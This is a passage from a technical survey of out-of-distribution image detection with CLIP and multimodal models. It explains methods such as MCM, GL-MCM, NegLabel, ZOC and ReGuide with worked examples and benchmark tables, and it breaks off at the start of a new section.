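Two harder tests used OOD images that resembled the ID ones. The first, the test with dogs as ID and wolves as OOD, had ten ID classes and 20 similar OOD classes. MCM accepted 5.0% of the OOD images, and 12.9% when the ID and OOD classes were swapped. The second test used photos of birds against land or water as ID, and similar backgrounds without birds as OOD. MCM accepted 5.9% of the OOD images, while a linear classifier trained on the bird images accepted 39.6%, presumably because it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. The image-only distance measure accepted the fewest, at 2.2%.

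These results suggest that MCM is good at rejecting lookalikes, but they come from very short lists of class names. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, tested it with all 1,000 ImageNet class names on SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes are semantically close to ImageNet's. It accepted 88.3% of the OOD images in SSB-hard and 79.2% in NINCO, only slightly better than a detector that accepts 95% of all images at random. The four easier sets are also imperfect, since De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet.

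### A known object next to an unknown one

MCM compares the names with a single vector for the whole image. CLIP builds that vector by blending information from all the image's regions, regardless of which ones contain a listed class, so an unlisted object can weaken the match. Suppose the dog from the earlier example sits next to the piano, and the similarities for the whole photograph are 0.23, 0.20 and 0.19. The MCM score is 0.341, so a threshold of 0.345 rejects the photograph even though it contains a dog.

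Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, set out to prevent these false rejections. They skip the final blending step and compare the names with each region separately, using a grid of 14 by 14 regions. The highest softmax share in any region becomes a local score, which they add to the ordinary one:

S_GL-MCM = S_MCM + λ S_local

With λ = 1 and a local score of 0.354 from the region that shows the dog, the mixed photograph has a total score of 0.695. If the best region of a photograph with only a piano scores 0.340, that photograph's total is 0.677. A threshold of 0.685 now accepts the photograph of the dog with the piano and rejects the one of the piano alone.

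To test this, Miyai and colleagues selected COCO images of everyday scenes that contained one ID class and at least one OOD object. The regional score reduced average FPR95 from 74.0% to 62.2%. On ImageNet, with λ = 0.5, it reduced FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%, probably because many ImageNet photographs also show several objects. Most pictures of stretchers, for example, include people. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 on ImageNet to 50.7%.

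The extra regions also create more chances for a false match. With COCO as ID, FPR95 on textures worsened from 65.1% to 72.1%. With ImageNet as ID, the local score alone accepted 92.4% of textures.

Whether a mixed image should pass depends on the task. Someone sorting photographs of dogs would want to keep one that also shows a piano. But if a piano has fallen onto the road in front of a car, a driving monitor with "car" on its list should raise an alarm. GL-MCM makes that alarm less likely because the region with the car scores well. A smaller λ gives more weight to the whole image, and λ = 0 recovers MCM. Even then, the result depends on how much each object contributes to the blended vector. Neither score has a term that responds specifically to an unlisted object.

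### What a list of names takes for granted

MCM assumes that its list of class names is complete. If the protected classifier can recognise trams but "tram" is not on the list, the detector may flag trams that the classifier would have handled well. Even with a complete list, MCM does little to detect covariate shift. A cartoon of a dog may match "a photo of a dog" well enough to pass, though a classifier trained only on photographs may fail on it.

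Each name also has to fit the images in its class. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. CLIP would be poor at matching images to internal codes, such as factory part numbers.

Finally, CLIP has to recognise the concepts and distinguish between them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that CLIP is poor at telling apart aircraft variants, flower species and car models from their names. In industrial inspection, CLIP-type models respond more to the type of object than to its defects, so a scratched part can look much like a clean one. MCM achieved a near-perfect FPR95 of 0.08% with car models as the ID classes, but the OOD images were plants, scenes and textures, so CLIP only had to recognise a car to reject them. Using car models missing from the list as OOD images would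 have been a much harder test. De la Jara and colleagues found MCM close to chance when the ID images were satellite tiles or line drawings, which didn't distinctly match any of their own class names.

### How much training images add

If class names alone describe the ID images badly, labelled examples can help. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines three classifiers: an ordinary one trained on the task, a linear one trained on CLIP's image features, and CLIP with class names only. It averages their class probabilities, and the OOD score is the entropy of that average, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. This raised average AUROC from MCM's 80.1% to 84.9% on ImageNet, from 74.4% to 88.6% on textures and from 79.3% to 95.9% on satellite images, with the largest gains in the domains least familiar to CLIP.

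A separate comparison gives a better idea of where the gains came from. It used a smaller ordinary classifier and scored every method by its highest class probability. The figures are AUROC on OOD classes similar to the ID ones:

| ID images | Names only | Linear classifier | All three combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satellite images | 72.5 | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| Textures | 59.6 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 75.1 | 76.9 | 82.2 |
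| ImageNet, including altered images | 66.2 | 60.4 | 68.1 |

On satellite images and textures, the linear classifier did better alone than combined with the class names, so the names were of little use once labelled images were available. On ImageNet, the combination beat each of its parts. The last row adds in-distribution images with corruptions or unusual styles, which the detector should still accept. In that test, the names alone beat the linear classifier, perhaps because they don't depend on how the images in one training set look.

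A few labelled images may be enough for some purposes. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and uses one to 16 images per class to estimate how uncertain each match is. CoOp replaces the template's fixed words with vectors learned from 16 images per class. In Kim and Hwang's tests on the four usual OOD sets, this change reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 43.6% to 36.6%.

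Kim and Hwang retrained both of CLIP's networks on the whole ImageNet training set, with an extra term that pulls ID images and texts closer together, and applied the same MCM score. FPR95 on the four usual sets fell only to 39.2%, worse than CoOp achieved with 16 images per class, and on Places it rose from 44.9% to 48.8%. The benefit was clearer on SSB-hard and NINCO, where average AUROC rose from 69.7% to 78.6%. Accuracy at naming the ID classes rose from 66.6% to 82.6%. On the four usual sets, though, adding words for things outside the class list to the original CLIP helped more than retraining, reducing FPR95 to 28.0%.

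## Adding words for what lies outside

MCM compares an image only with the names of known classes. If those classes are "bird", "cat" and "dog", it can detect that a photograph of a boat fits them poorly, but not that the photograph fits "sailboat" well. A detector that also has words for things outside the known classes can use both facts, but it is hard to choose those words before knowing which inputs will appear.

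### When someone already knows the names

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided the difficulty by giving CLIP the names of the OOD classes. They applied a softmax to an image's similarities with all the names, known and unknown, and used the total share of the known names as the normality score. Their main test paired CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny photographs with 100 and 10 classes. No class is in both, but some are close, such as "pickup truck" and "truck". The figures are AUROC:

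| ID images | OOD images | Known names only | With outside words |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 |

For the house numbers, the only word given for what lay outside was "number". Fort and colleagues also sorted CIFAR images by eye and reached an AUROC of about 96%, so CLIP came close to human performance when given the right names.

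Both results are 94.68% because they come from the same calculation. Both lists share one softmax, so the known and unknown shares add up to one, and swapping the roles of the two collections only changes each score to one minus its original value. The program has become an ordinary classifier with two groups of labels, which together include a name for everything in the test.

Users sometimes know the names of likely outliers but have no pictures of them, which is the case Fort and colleagues had in mind. For example, the manager of a paper-recycling line may know that batteries and nappies turn up on the belt. But people mostly want OOD detection for things they did not think to list, and a test that gives the detector the outliers' names can't measure how well it handles unlisted ones.

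### Mining a dictionary

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, replace the true names with thousands of dictionary words, which they call negative labels. Their detector, NegLabel, takes the words from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, and needs no training:

1. A program collects tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and puts each into the template "The nice …". CLIP turns these texts, and the known class names in the same template, into vectors.
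2. For each candidate word, the program computes the cosine similarity with every class name. It ignores the closest 5% of the class names and records the similarity to the next closest. With 1,000 classes, that is roughly the 50th closest name.
3. It keeps the 10,000 candidates with the lowest recorded similarity.
4. When a new image arrives, the program computes its similarities s to the K known names and n to the M negative labels. The score is the known names' share of the softmax, at a temperature τ of 0.01.

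S(x) = Σ_i exp(s_i / τ) / [Σ_i exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_j exp(n_j / τ)]

5. To limit the effect of chance matches, the program actually splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes this score with each group separately, and averages the results.

The mining takes a few minutes and only has to happen once. Scoring adds about a millisecond per image. Jiang and colleagues ignore the closest class names in step 2 so that a few unusual classes can't rule out otherwise useful words. The drawback is that a word can lie very close to a handful of known classes and still become a negative label.

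### A boat among animals

Suppose the known classes are bird, cat and dog, and the negative labels are sailboat, harbour and teapot. A photograph of a boat has these similarities:

| Known name | Similarity | Negative label | Similarity |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| bird | 0.20 | sailboat | 0.29 |
| cat | 0.19 | harbour | 0.26 |
| dog | 0.19 | teapot | 0.17 |

Dividing by 0.01 gives exponents of 20, 19 and 19 for the animals and 29, 26 and 17 for the others. After cancelling a common factor of e²⁰, the known names contribute 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.74 and the negative labels contribute e⁹ + e⁶ + e⁻³ ≈ 8,507. The known share is therefore 1.74 / 8,508 ≈ 0.0002. A softmax over the three animals alone gives "bird" the largest value, 1 / 1.74 ≈ 0.58, which is a much weaker warning that the input is out of distribution.

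The method can work even if the list lacks the exact name. Without "sailboat", the word "harbour" would still lower the known share to 0.004. But if "teapot" were the only outside word, the share would be 0.97 and the boat would be mistaken for a known animal. The method works when at least one outside word fits the image clearly better than any known name.

NegLabel also needs the low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the boat's known share would be 0.49, because the exponentials of 0.29 and 0.17 are close. Low temperatures don't cause the trouble here that they cause for MCM, because NegLabel adds the shares of all the known classes together, so it doesn't matter how a husky's share divides between "husky" and "malamute".

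Averaging over groups limits how much one fitting word can lower the score. If "sailboat" and "harbour" fall into the same group and no other group has a word that fits, only one of the 100 scores drops and the average falls by about 0.01. An image needs fitting words in many groups to get a low score. This prevents one accidental match from giving a photograph of a dog a low score, but it also means that one exactly right word among 10,000 has little effect.

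Outside words also let the detector respond to an unlisted object next to a listed one. In the earlier example of a dog beside a piano, the photograph had similarities of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.19 to dog, car and boat. If "piano" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.25, the known share in its group is only 0.13. This low share is useful for the driving monitor but not for the person sorting photographs of dogs.

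### Why more words help, up to a point

Jiang and colleagues explain the value of a long list with a simplified model. Treat each negative label as a test that an image either matches or does not. An ID image matches any given label with probability p₁, and an OOD image with a higher probability p₂. If the M labels are independent, the gap between the expected numbers of matches is M(p₂ − p₁), which grows in proportion to M. The random variation grows only with the square root of M, so the two kinds of image become easier to separate:

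FPR95 ≈ Φ( [1.645 √(Mp₁(1 − p₁)) − M(p₂ − p₁)] / √(Mp₂(1 − p₂)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If ID images match 1% of labels and OOD images match 2%, the formula gives an FPR95 of 14% with 1,000 labels and practically zero with 10,000.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real words are far from independent. An image that matches "sailboat" probably matches "yacht" and "schooner" too, so each further boat word adds less. Since the program picks the most distant words first, a longer list also includes words closer to the known classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID, FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 mined words to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000.

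With lists of only 100 words, the words farthest from ImageNet's class names gave an AUROC of 53%, barely above chance, whereas words picked at random from WordNet gave 90%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the most distant words are also far from the OOD images, and so do not help to detect them.

### What the ImageNet results depend on

Jiang and colleagues used the four usual OOD sets. They also repeated Fort and colleagues' experiment by adding the true names of the OOD classes, which shows roughly how much a perfect choice of words could achieve with the same CLIP. The figures are FPR95:

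| OOD images | MCM | NegLabel | True OOD names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 32.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| SUN (scenes) | 38.8 | 20.5 | 7.1 |
| Places (scenes) | 46.2 | 35.6 | 25.3 |
| Textures | 58.5 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| Average | 43.9 | 25.4 | 14.7 |

On plants, the dictionary did almost as well as the true names. ImageNet has many animals and foods but few plants, so WordNet's plant names are far from the known classes and close to the OOD images. Scenes are harder because they often contain several things, some of which may resemble ImageNet classes. Even with the true names, CLIP accepted about a quarter of the Places images and about a quarter of the texture images as in-distribution, so choosing better words would not remove every error.

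About half of NegLabel's advantage over MCM comes just from having a large vocabulary. With 10,000 random WordNet words instead of mined ones, FPR95 was 34.7%, roughly midway between the two methods' rates.

The choice of dictionary matters more than Jiang and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust. When they mined negative labels from English Wikipedia titles, FPR95 rose to 47.8%, which is worse than MCM with no outside words. French titles gave 54.7%. Many titles name particular people, places and events, which CLIP may not be able to connect with anything visible in a photograph. A plain list of English nouns and adjectives did much better, at 30.6%.

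The template also had a large effect. Replacing "The nice …" with "A photo of a …" raised FPR95 from 25.4% to 36.8%. The default template, number of words and cut-off for close class names were those that did best on these same four OOD sets, so results on other kinds of unknown inputs will probably be somewhat worse than the headline figure.

NegLabel also improved on MCM in harder tests. FPR95 fell only from 6.0% to 5.1% when the ten-class list that includes dogs was ID and the 20-class list that includes wolves was OOD, but it fell from 13.0% to 4.6% with the roles reversed. When the ID list had 100 ImageNet classes and the OOD images came from ten similar ones, FPR95 fell from 60.0% to 40.2%, so the detector still accepted two in five unknown images. The mining step favours distant words, but words closer to the known classes are probably more useful for detecting their close relatives.

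NegLabel handled ID images in unusual styles much better than MCM did. When the ID images were black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, MCM's FPR95 was 70.1% and NegLabel's was 27.4%, almost as low as with photographs. This helps if the user wants to accept every dog, photographed or drawn, but not if the detector protects a classifier trained only on photographs. Outside words mainly help the detector catch semantic shift, and they may make it less sensitive to covariate shift.

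### Other sources of outside words

A detector can use the negation of each known class instead of guessing which unknown classes might appear. CLIPN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a learned "no" prompt and a specialised text encoder, as Li and colleagues describe in their survey of CLIP-based detectors. It compares the image with a normal text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and with a negated version of that text. If the known classes are dog, car and boat, a photograph of a piano should match all three negated texts, even if nobody anticipated pianos.

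The approach requires extra training data and a text encoder that can represent "no", which CLIP's original encoder often fails to do. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, CLIPN's average FPR95 was 31.1%, against 25.4% for NegLabel. The gap widened with a smaller version of CLIP, to 40.1% against 27.9%. CLIPN did better than NegLabel on textures, perhaps because a close-up of a surface is easier to recognise as "not any of these" than to match with a dictionary word.

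The conjugated semantic pool (CSP), which Chen, Gao and Xu proposed in 2024, still takes its words from WordNet but combines adjectives and nouns into a broader set of prompts. In tests by De la Jara and colleagues that included OOD classes close to ImageNet's, CSP had an FPR95 of 41.5%, compared with 46.2% for NegLabel and 60.0% for MCM.

Cao and colleagues (2024) instead use a language model to generate names for possible outliers. Their method, EOE, uses prompts such as "Give three categories that visually resemble a horse" and adds the answers to the labels compared with each image. Unlike NegLabel, which selects words far from the known classes, EOE adds words for things that look like them. A detector needs such words when, for example, a donkey appears among images of horses.

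Proposed words for things that look like a known class can cause false alarms. Suppose the language model proposes "pony" and a photograph of a horse has a similarity of 0.28 to "horse". In a list with only those two words, if the photograph's similarity to "pony" is 0.27, the known share falls from 1 to 0.73. If it is 0.29, the share falls to 0.27 and an ordinary horse may trigger an alarm. A filter for near-synonyms is therefore important. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to locating objects in images, uses a language model to propose candidates and then measures each candidate's cosine similarity to every known label.

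He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, use a language model to describe the borders between known classes. They first sort the classes into families, such as large carnivores. The model then lists features that distinguish a tiger from the wolf, bear, leopard and lion, such as striped fur. Each feature gives one positive prompt for the tiger and one negative prompt for each of the other four, such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". With N features per class, each of the five carnivores gets N positive prompts and 4N negative ones.

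He and colleagues train additional layers on labelled ID images so that the wolf's negative prompt moves towards pictures of wolves and away from pictures of tigers. The method therefore does not rely on CLIP's handling of the word "no". A graph network then passes information from the prompts to the image features, from which the detector computes an energy score. With CIFAR-100 as ID, AUROC exceeded the best competing method's by 4.4 points on textures and 4.0 on scenes, but by only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. All the prompts concern differences within the known list, and a feature that separates a wolf from a tiger need not separate either of them from an animal outside the list. This may explain the small gain on CIFAR-10, where one might have expected the largest because its classes are the closest to the known ones.

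### Checking what a language model writes

A language model can also write false descriptions. Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using descriptions of the known classes rather than words for what lies outside them. They asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, for visual features of each class and compared images with those features instead of the class name alone. For a hen, the model wrongly listed a "featherless head".

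The descriptions improved classification on all five ID datasets tested but worsened OOD detection on four of them. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.0%, while FPR95 rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Classification only requires the right class to score higher than the other known classes. OOD detection also requires unknown images to score low, and a list of features gives an unknown image more chances to match something, since a feature like "yellow beak" fits many birds besides hens.

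Dai and colleagues keep a description only if the model describes the class consistently. They sample several sets of features for each class, and CLIP uses each set to retrieve 50 images from a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones. Two sets count as consistent if the cosine similarity between their retrieval results is at least 0.9, which means they share at least 45 images. If the largest consistent group contains at least half of the sets, the detector uses the description; otherwise it uses the class name alone. They compare images because two differently worded lists can describe the same animal.

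The full method also runs an object detector on each image and compares the names of the objects it finds with the descriptions. Its FPR95 on ImageNet was 37.7%, which rose to 47.9% when Dai and colleagues removed the consistency check and to 40.5% when they removed the object detector. The check measures only consistency, so an error that the model repeats every time would pass. The check's pool of images comes from ImageNet's training set. A user with no images from the task would have to find a substitute, and the method did worse with small pools that lacked variety.

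The same kind of check might help with imagined outliers. An imagined outlier that actually describes a hen mostly causes the detector to reject images of hens, whereas a wrong feature for "hen" mostly causes it to accept unknown images.

### Nearly the same words for every task

NegLabel's mining step should adapt the outside words to the known classes. De la Jara and colleagues tested whether it does, as part of an audit of seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the mined words were the same as those for ImageNet, even though the known classes had changed from a thousand kinds of object to ten digits.

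This fits the odd result with the 100 most distant words. If some words are far from almost everything in CLIP's space, they will rank as distant from any list of classes. The mining step may then mostly collect unusual words rather than plausible alternatives to the task's classes.

CSP has the same problem in a milder form. The following FPR95 figures come from a slightly different run of the tests, so the differences from MCM do not exactly match those above:

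| ID images | MCM | NegLabel | CSP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 60.0 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 32.2 | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 69.0 | 56.7 |

Fort and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt de la Jara and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lies in WordNet's coverage rather than the mining procedure. Ten everyday nouns, including "airplane" and "frog", were enough to raise AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 69% to 95%, and any English dictionary contains them. NegLabel's AUROC on CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD sets including CIFAR-10, was only 67%. WordNet had useful words for at least one of those sets, so either the mining step did not select them or thousands of less relevant words outweighed them.

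The trouble on MNIST may come more from the known names. CLIP identified only 38% of the digits correctly from their class names. If a handwritten seven fits "seven" poorly, one of 10,000 dictionary words may easily fit it better. The image's known share then drops, so the threshold must be lowered to keep accepting 95% of the digits, which lets more unknown images through.

NegLabel beat MCM on 14 of the 17 datasets, losing only on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Most of the datasets on which it won shared a pool of ImageNet-style OOD images, whereas the CIFAR and MNIST tests used their own. Much of the evidence therefore shows that WordNet suits one collection of unknowns across different sets of known classes, not that a fixed vocabulary usually suffices.

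Jiang and colleagues address the objection that WordNet may contain the names of the OOD test classes. They consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, and they recommend adding likely unknowns by hand. This defence is reasonable for users whose unexpected inputs resemble ordinary photographs of ordinary things. But users still have to predict what unexpected inputs will look like, and a large vocabulary can make that prediction seem more complete than it is.

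A user can test part of that prediction before relying on the detector by running ID images through it. If the outside words fit those images too well, as they probably do on MNIST, the user can remove the offending words or abandon the list. This test cannot show which outside words are missing. That becomes apparent only when an unknown object fits a known name better than anything else on the list and the detector accepts it as normal.

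## Letting the model describe the image

A generative model can write words for each image as it arrives, so nobody has to predict what will turn up, which a list of outside words prepared in advance would require. The detector compares the model's words with the known class names, so it depends on how well the model describes images, including images of unfamiliar things.

### Candidate words from a caption

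Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, built ZOC, an early detector of this kind. CLIP cannot write text, so they attached a decoder, a network that produces text one word at a time, to CLIP's image encoder. The decoder was BERT-large, a language model from 2018, which they trained on the captions in COCO. They left CLIP itself unchanged. For each new image, ZOC works as follows:

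1. The decoder writes a caption. At each position in the caption, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The program keeps the 35 likeliest words at each position, not just the one that ends up in the caption.
3. It adds these words to the known class names, puts each into the template "This is a photo of a …", and measures its similarity to the image with CLIP.
4. A softmax turns the similarities into shares. The OOD score is the total share of the generated words.

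S_ZOC(x) = 1 − Σ_{known y} p(y | x)

A high score means the image is OOD, the reverse of NegLabel's score. Esmaeilpour and colleagues wanted variety because the single best caption contains only a few useful words. A ten-word caption can yield up to 350 candidates. Most will be wrong for the image, but they do little harm if CLIP gives them low similarities.

The main example is a photograph of a boat, with airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog as the known classes. The decoder never produces the word "boat", but other words it generates fit the photograph better than the six class names do. They receive most of the softmax probability, so the detector correctly flags the image as out-of-distribution.

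The experiments split collections of small photographs into known and unknown classes. The table compares ZOC with CLIP's ordinary confidence and with CAC, a method that retrains CLIP on labelled images of the known classes. The figures are AUROC:

| Known and unknown classes | CLIP confidence | CLIP with CAC | ZOC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown | 88.0 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 known and 80 unknown | 78.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
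| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Average of all five tests | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

ZOC beat CLIP's confidence in every test, so the generated words helped. Its average lead over CAC was only 1.1 points, and CAC did better on CIFAR-100, although Esmaeilpour and colleagues claim a large margin over the other methods. ZOC uses no images from the task, but the tests still suit its decoder. The decoder learned from captioned photographs of everyday things, and many of the "unknown" classes are everyday things too.

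### When a good description competes with the right name

Two errors on TinyImageNet show how the method can fail. In the first, the decoder wrote "coffee" for a photograph of an espresso, which was a known class. The word was accurate, but it took softmax probability away from "espresso" and gave an in-distribution image a high OOD score. In the second, an image of guacamole, an unknown class, got a low score because the known class name "frying pan" matched it better than the generated words did.

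Some invented similarities show how the two errors can combine. At a temperature of 0.01, and ignoring all other words:

| Image | Known name | Generated words | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Espresso (ID) | espresso 0.28 | coffee 0.28, cup 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Guacamole (OOD) | frying pan 0.26 | bowl 0.25, food 0.24 | 0.33 |

No threshold can accept the espresso and reject the guacamole, because the decoder described the espresso too well and the guacamole too vaguely. A better decoder would fix the vague description but might worsen the problem with the espresso, since it would also find more accurate alternatives to the known names.

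Ming and colleagues object that nothing prevents the generated words from overlapping with the known classes. They also doubt that the decoder would work on ImageNet, since COCO's captions do not cover many of ImageNet's categories. For a fairer comparison with MCM, they replaced the decoder with ClipCap, which was trained on a much larger set of captions. ClipCap writes captions using CLIP's image encoder and the 2019 language model GPT-2. A parser then extracts the nouns, and a filter deletes any that exactly match a known class name.

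Without the filter, a duplicate would take about half of the correct class name's softmax share and make a normal image look out-of-distribution. The filter would not help with the espresso, though, because "coffee" and "espresso" are different strings.

MCM outperformed this improved version on all four of the usual OOD sets, with the 20-class ImageNet list as ID. Ming and colleagues also found that poor captions made detection worse. But their version used only the nouns from one caption, whereas ZOC collects hundreds of candidates. The result is therefore stronger evidence against detectors that rely on a single caption than against generating words for each image.

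### Asking a model how confident it is

Large generative models can name what is in an image and state how sure they are, so they can detect out-of-distribution images without CLIP. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) tested this with 200 ImageNet classes. The prompt listed the class names, added the option "none of these classes", and asked for a prediction and a confidence between 0 and 100 for every option. It also included sample answers for one familiar and one unfamiliar image, because models shown only one example tended to copy it. A program then applied a softmax to the confidences and used the largest value among the known classes as the normality score.

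The OOD images came from five collections, including the difficult SSB-hard and NINCO. With the ID images, there were 23,031 in total. OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP that its developers described in 2023, served as a comparison. FPR95 and AUROC cover only the images for which a model gave a usable answer:

| Model | Usable answers (%) | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.5 | 23.5 | 88.5 |
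| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 91.9 | 33.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 80.4 | 49.0 | 73.7 |
| GLM-4v-9B (2024) | 89.0 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| InternVL2-76B (2024) | 97.4 | 100.0 | 74.1 |
| InternVL2-26B (2024) | 62.7 | 76.0 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 71.6 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 100.0 | 61.4 | 83.5 |

On NINCO, GPT-4o accepted 22.3% of the unknown images, compared with 55.8% for a leading detector trained on ImageNet photographs. Skipping hard images does not explain its advantage over OpenCLIP, which still accepted 58.5% when Kim and colleagues counted only the images that GPT-4o had answered. GPT-4o did worse on SSB-hard, where it accepted 39.0% of the unknown images.

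Two of the three models with a result of 100% had an AUROC well above chance, so they did not fail completely. The results reached 100% because most scores were either 0 or 100. If a model answers "none of these classes" with full confidence for more than 5% of the ID images, those images all get the lowest possible score. Any threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must then accept the lowest score, and therefore every OOD image.

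A second run shows how fragile this makes FPR95. On a smaller sample of 4,170 images, InternVL2-76B's AUROC was almost unchanged at 75.3%, but its FPR95 was 44.5% instead of 100%. Presumably the share of ID images with the lowest score had dropped just below 5%. The model answered "none of these classes" for 55.5% of the OOD images in that sample, and the 44.5% is the remainder. In effect, the model was giving a yes-or-no answer, and its stated confidence was of almost no use for setting a threshold.

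The scoring formula may make this worse. If the program applies the softmax directly to numbers between 0 and 100, an answer of 60 for one class and 40 for another gives the first a share of more than 99.9999%, which hides the uncertainty in the model's answer. Dividing each number by the total would preserve that uncertainty, but it would not help when a model gives one class 100 and the rest 0.

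### Refusals and unusable answers

A similarity method always produces a score, but a generative model may not give a usable answer. GPT-4o failed to identify the image in 3,225 cases (14%), for example by apologizing and saying it could not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to identify it in 2,550 cases and used classes that were not on the list in another 1,940. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely declined, but in 1,558 cases its prediction was not the class to which it had given the highest confidence. Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) did worst, giving a usable answer for less than 1% of images.

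All three commercial models refused to classify some images in SSB-hard because they showed underwear or guns, whereas the open models answered. But failures occurred throughout the collections, including among ordinary ID images. GPT-4o had more trouble with small images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC was 98.3%, but only 66.4% of its answers were usable.

A working monitor would have to decide what to do with unusable answers, which the results leave out. The cautious choice is to treat each one as an alarm. If GPT-4o's failures are spread evenly, this would flag 14.5% of normal images, and the threshold would flag 5% of the rest, giving a false alarm rate of about 19% instead of the intended 5%. Accepting the images instead would let unknown objects through whenever the model gave no usable answer. The monitor could also ask the model again, but that would take more time.

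Careful instructions reduce the number of faulty answers. When the prompt described only the task and the "none" option, InternVL2-76B produced 1,280 faulty answers to 4,170 images. It produced 147 after Kim and colleagues added guidelines and sample answers.

### Names suggested for each image

Kim and colleagues then used the models to propose outside words, in a method they call Reflexive Guidance, or ReGuide. It has two stages:

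1. The model sees the image and suggests 20 classes that look similar to it and 20 that look dissimilar or belong to another domain. A program removes duplicates and any name that exactly matches a known class.
2. The model sees the image again with the original prompt, which now includes the suggested names as extra options. The score is still the largest share among the known classes.

The suggestions worked as intended on one photograph of a doughnut. The model had called it a bagel, a known class, but the suggestions let it choose "chocolate dipped donut" instead, and the detector correctly rejected the image.

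The results come from the smaller sample, which contained 400 ID images. FPR90 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of ID images. That threshold wrongly rejects 10% of ID images, twice as many as the threshold used for FPR95.

| Model | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR90 | Usable answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 61.0 |
| with ReGuide | 93.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 86.1 |
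| InternVL2-76B | 75.3 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 97.3 |
| with ReGuide | 90.6 | 64.4 | 8.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 19.3 | 15.6 | 87.6 |
| with ReGuide | 94.6 | 25.7 | 4.0 | 79.6 |

The smallest of the three models improved on every measure. For the other two, AUROC and FPR90 improved while FPR95 got worse. GPT-4o also gave fewer usable answers. Its FPR95 on plants, normally an easy test, rose from 1.8% to 17.1%.

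Kim and colleagues attribute the worse FPR95 to a few poorly labelled ID images, not to ReGuide. Some of their examples support this, such as a photograph labelled "bee" in which a plant fills most of the picture. But GPT-4o also rejected a photograph labelled "canoe" because it ranked its own suggestion, "kayaking gear", higher. A user with "canoe" on the list would regard that as a false alarm. The espresso example showed the same problem with a much weaker describer. The evidence is also thin, since only about 16 to 20 ID photographs determine where a 95% threshold falls.

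ReGuide's suggestions worked far better than a list based on the class names alone. When GPT-4o proposed names from only the 200 class names, InternVL2-26B reached an AUROC of just 65.9%. But this comparison favours ReGuide, because the text-based list had only 40 fixed names to cover every possible unknown, whereas NegLabel uses 10,000.

The similar names probably contribute most to detection. In the published examples, GPT-4o's "dissimilar" names for a dog, a bird and a scaly surface were almost identical, each list starting with an umbrella, a wristwatch and a bicycle in some order, so that half of the list is close to a fixed set of negative labels.

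The method is slow for a camera. Stating a confidence for each of the 201 original options takes about 1,900 tokens, the word fragments a language model generates one after another. At 100 tokens a second, one image would take 19 seconds. Kim and colleagues estimate that ReGuide adds 14% to the computation, so the extra stage matters much less than the long answer the original prompt already required.

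### Showing the model other images

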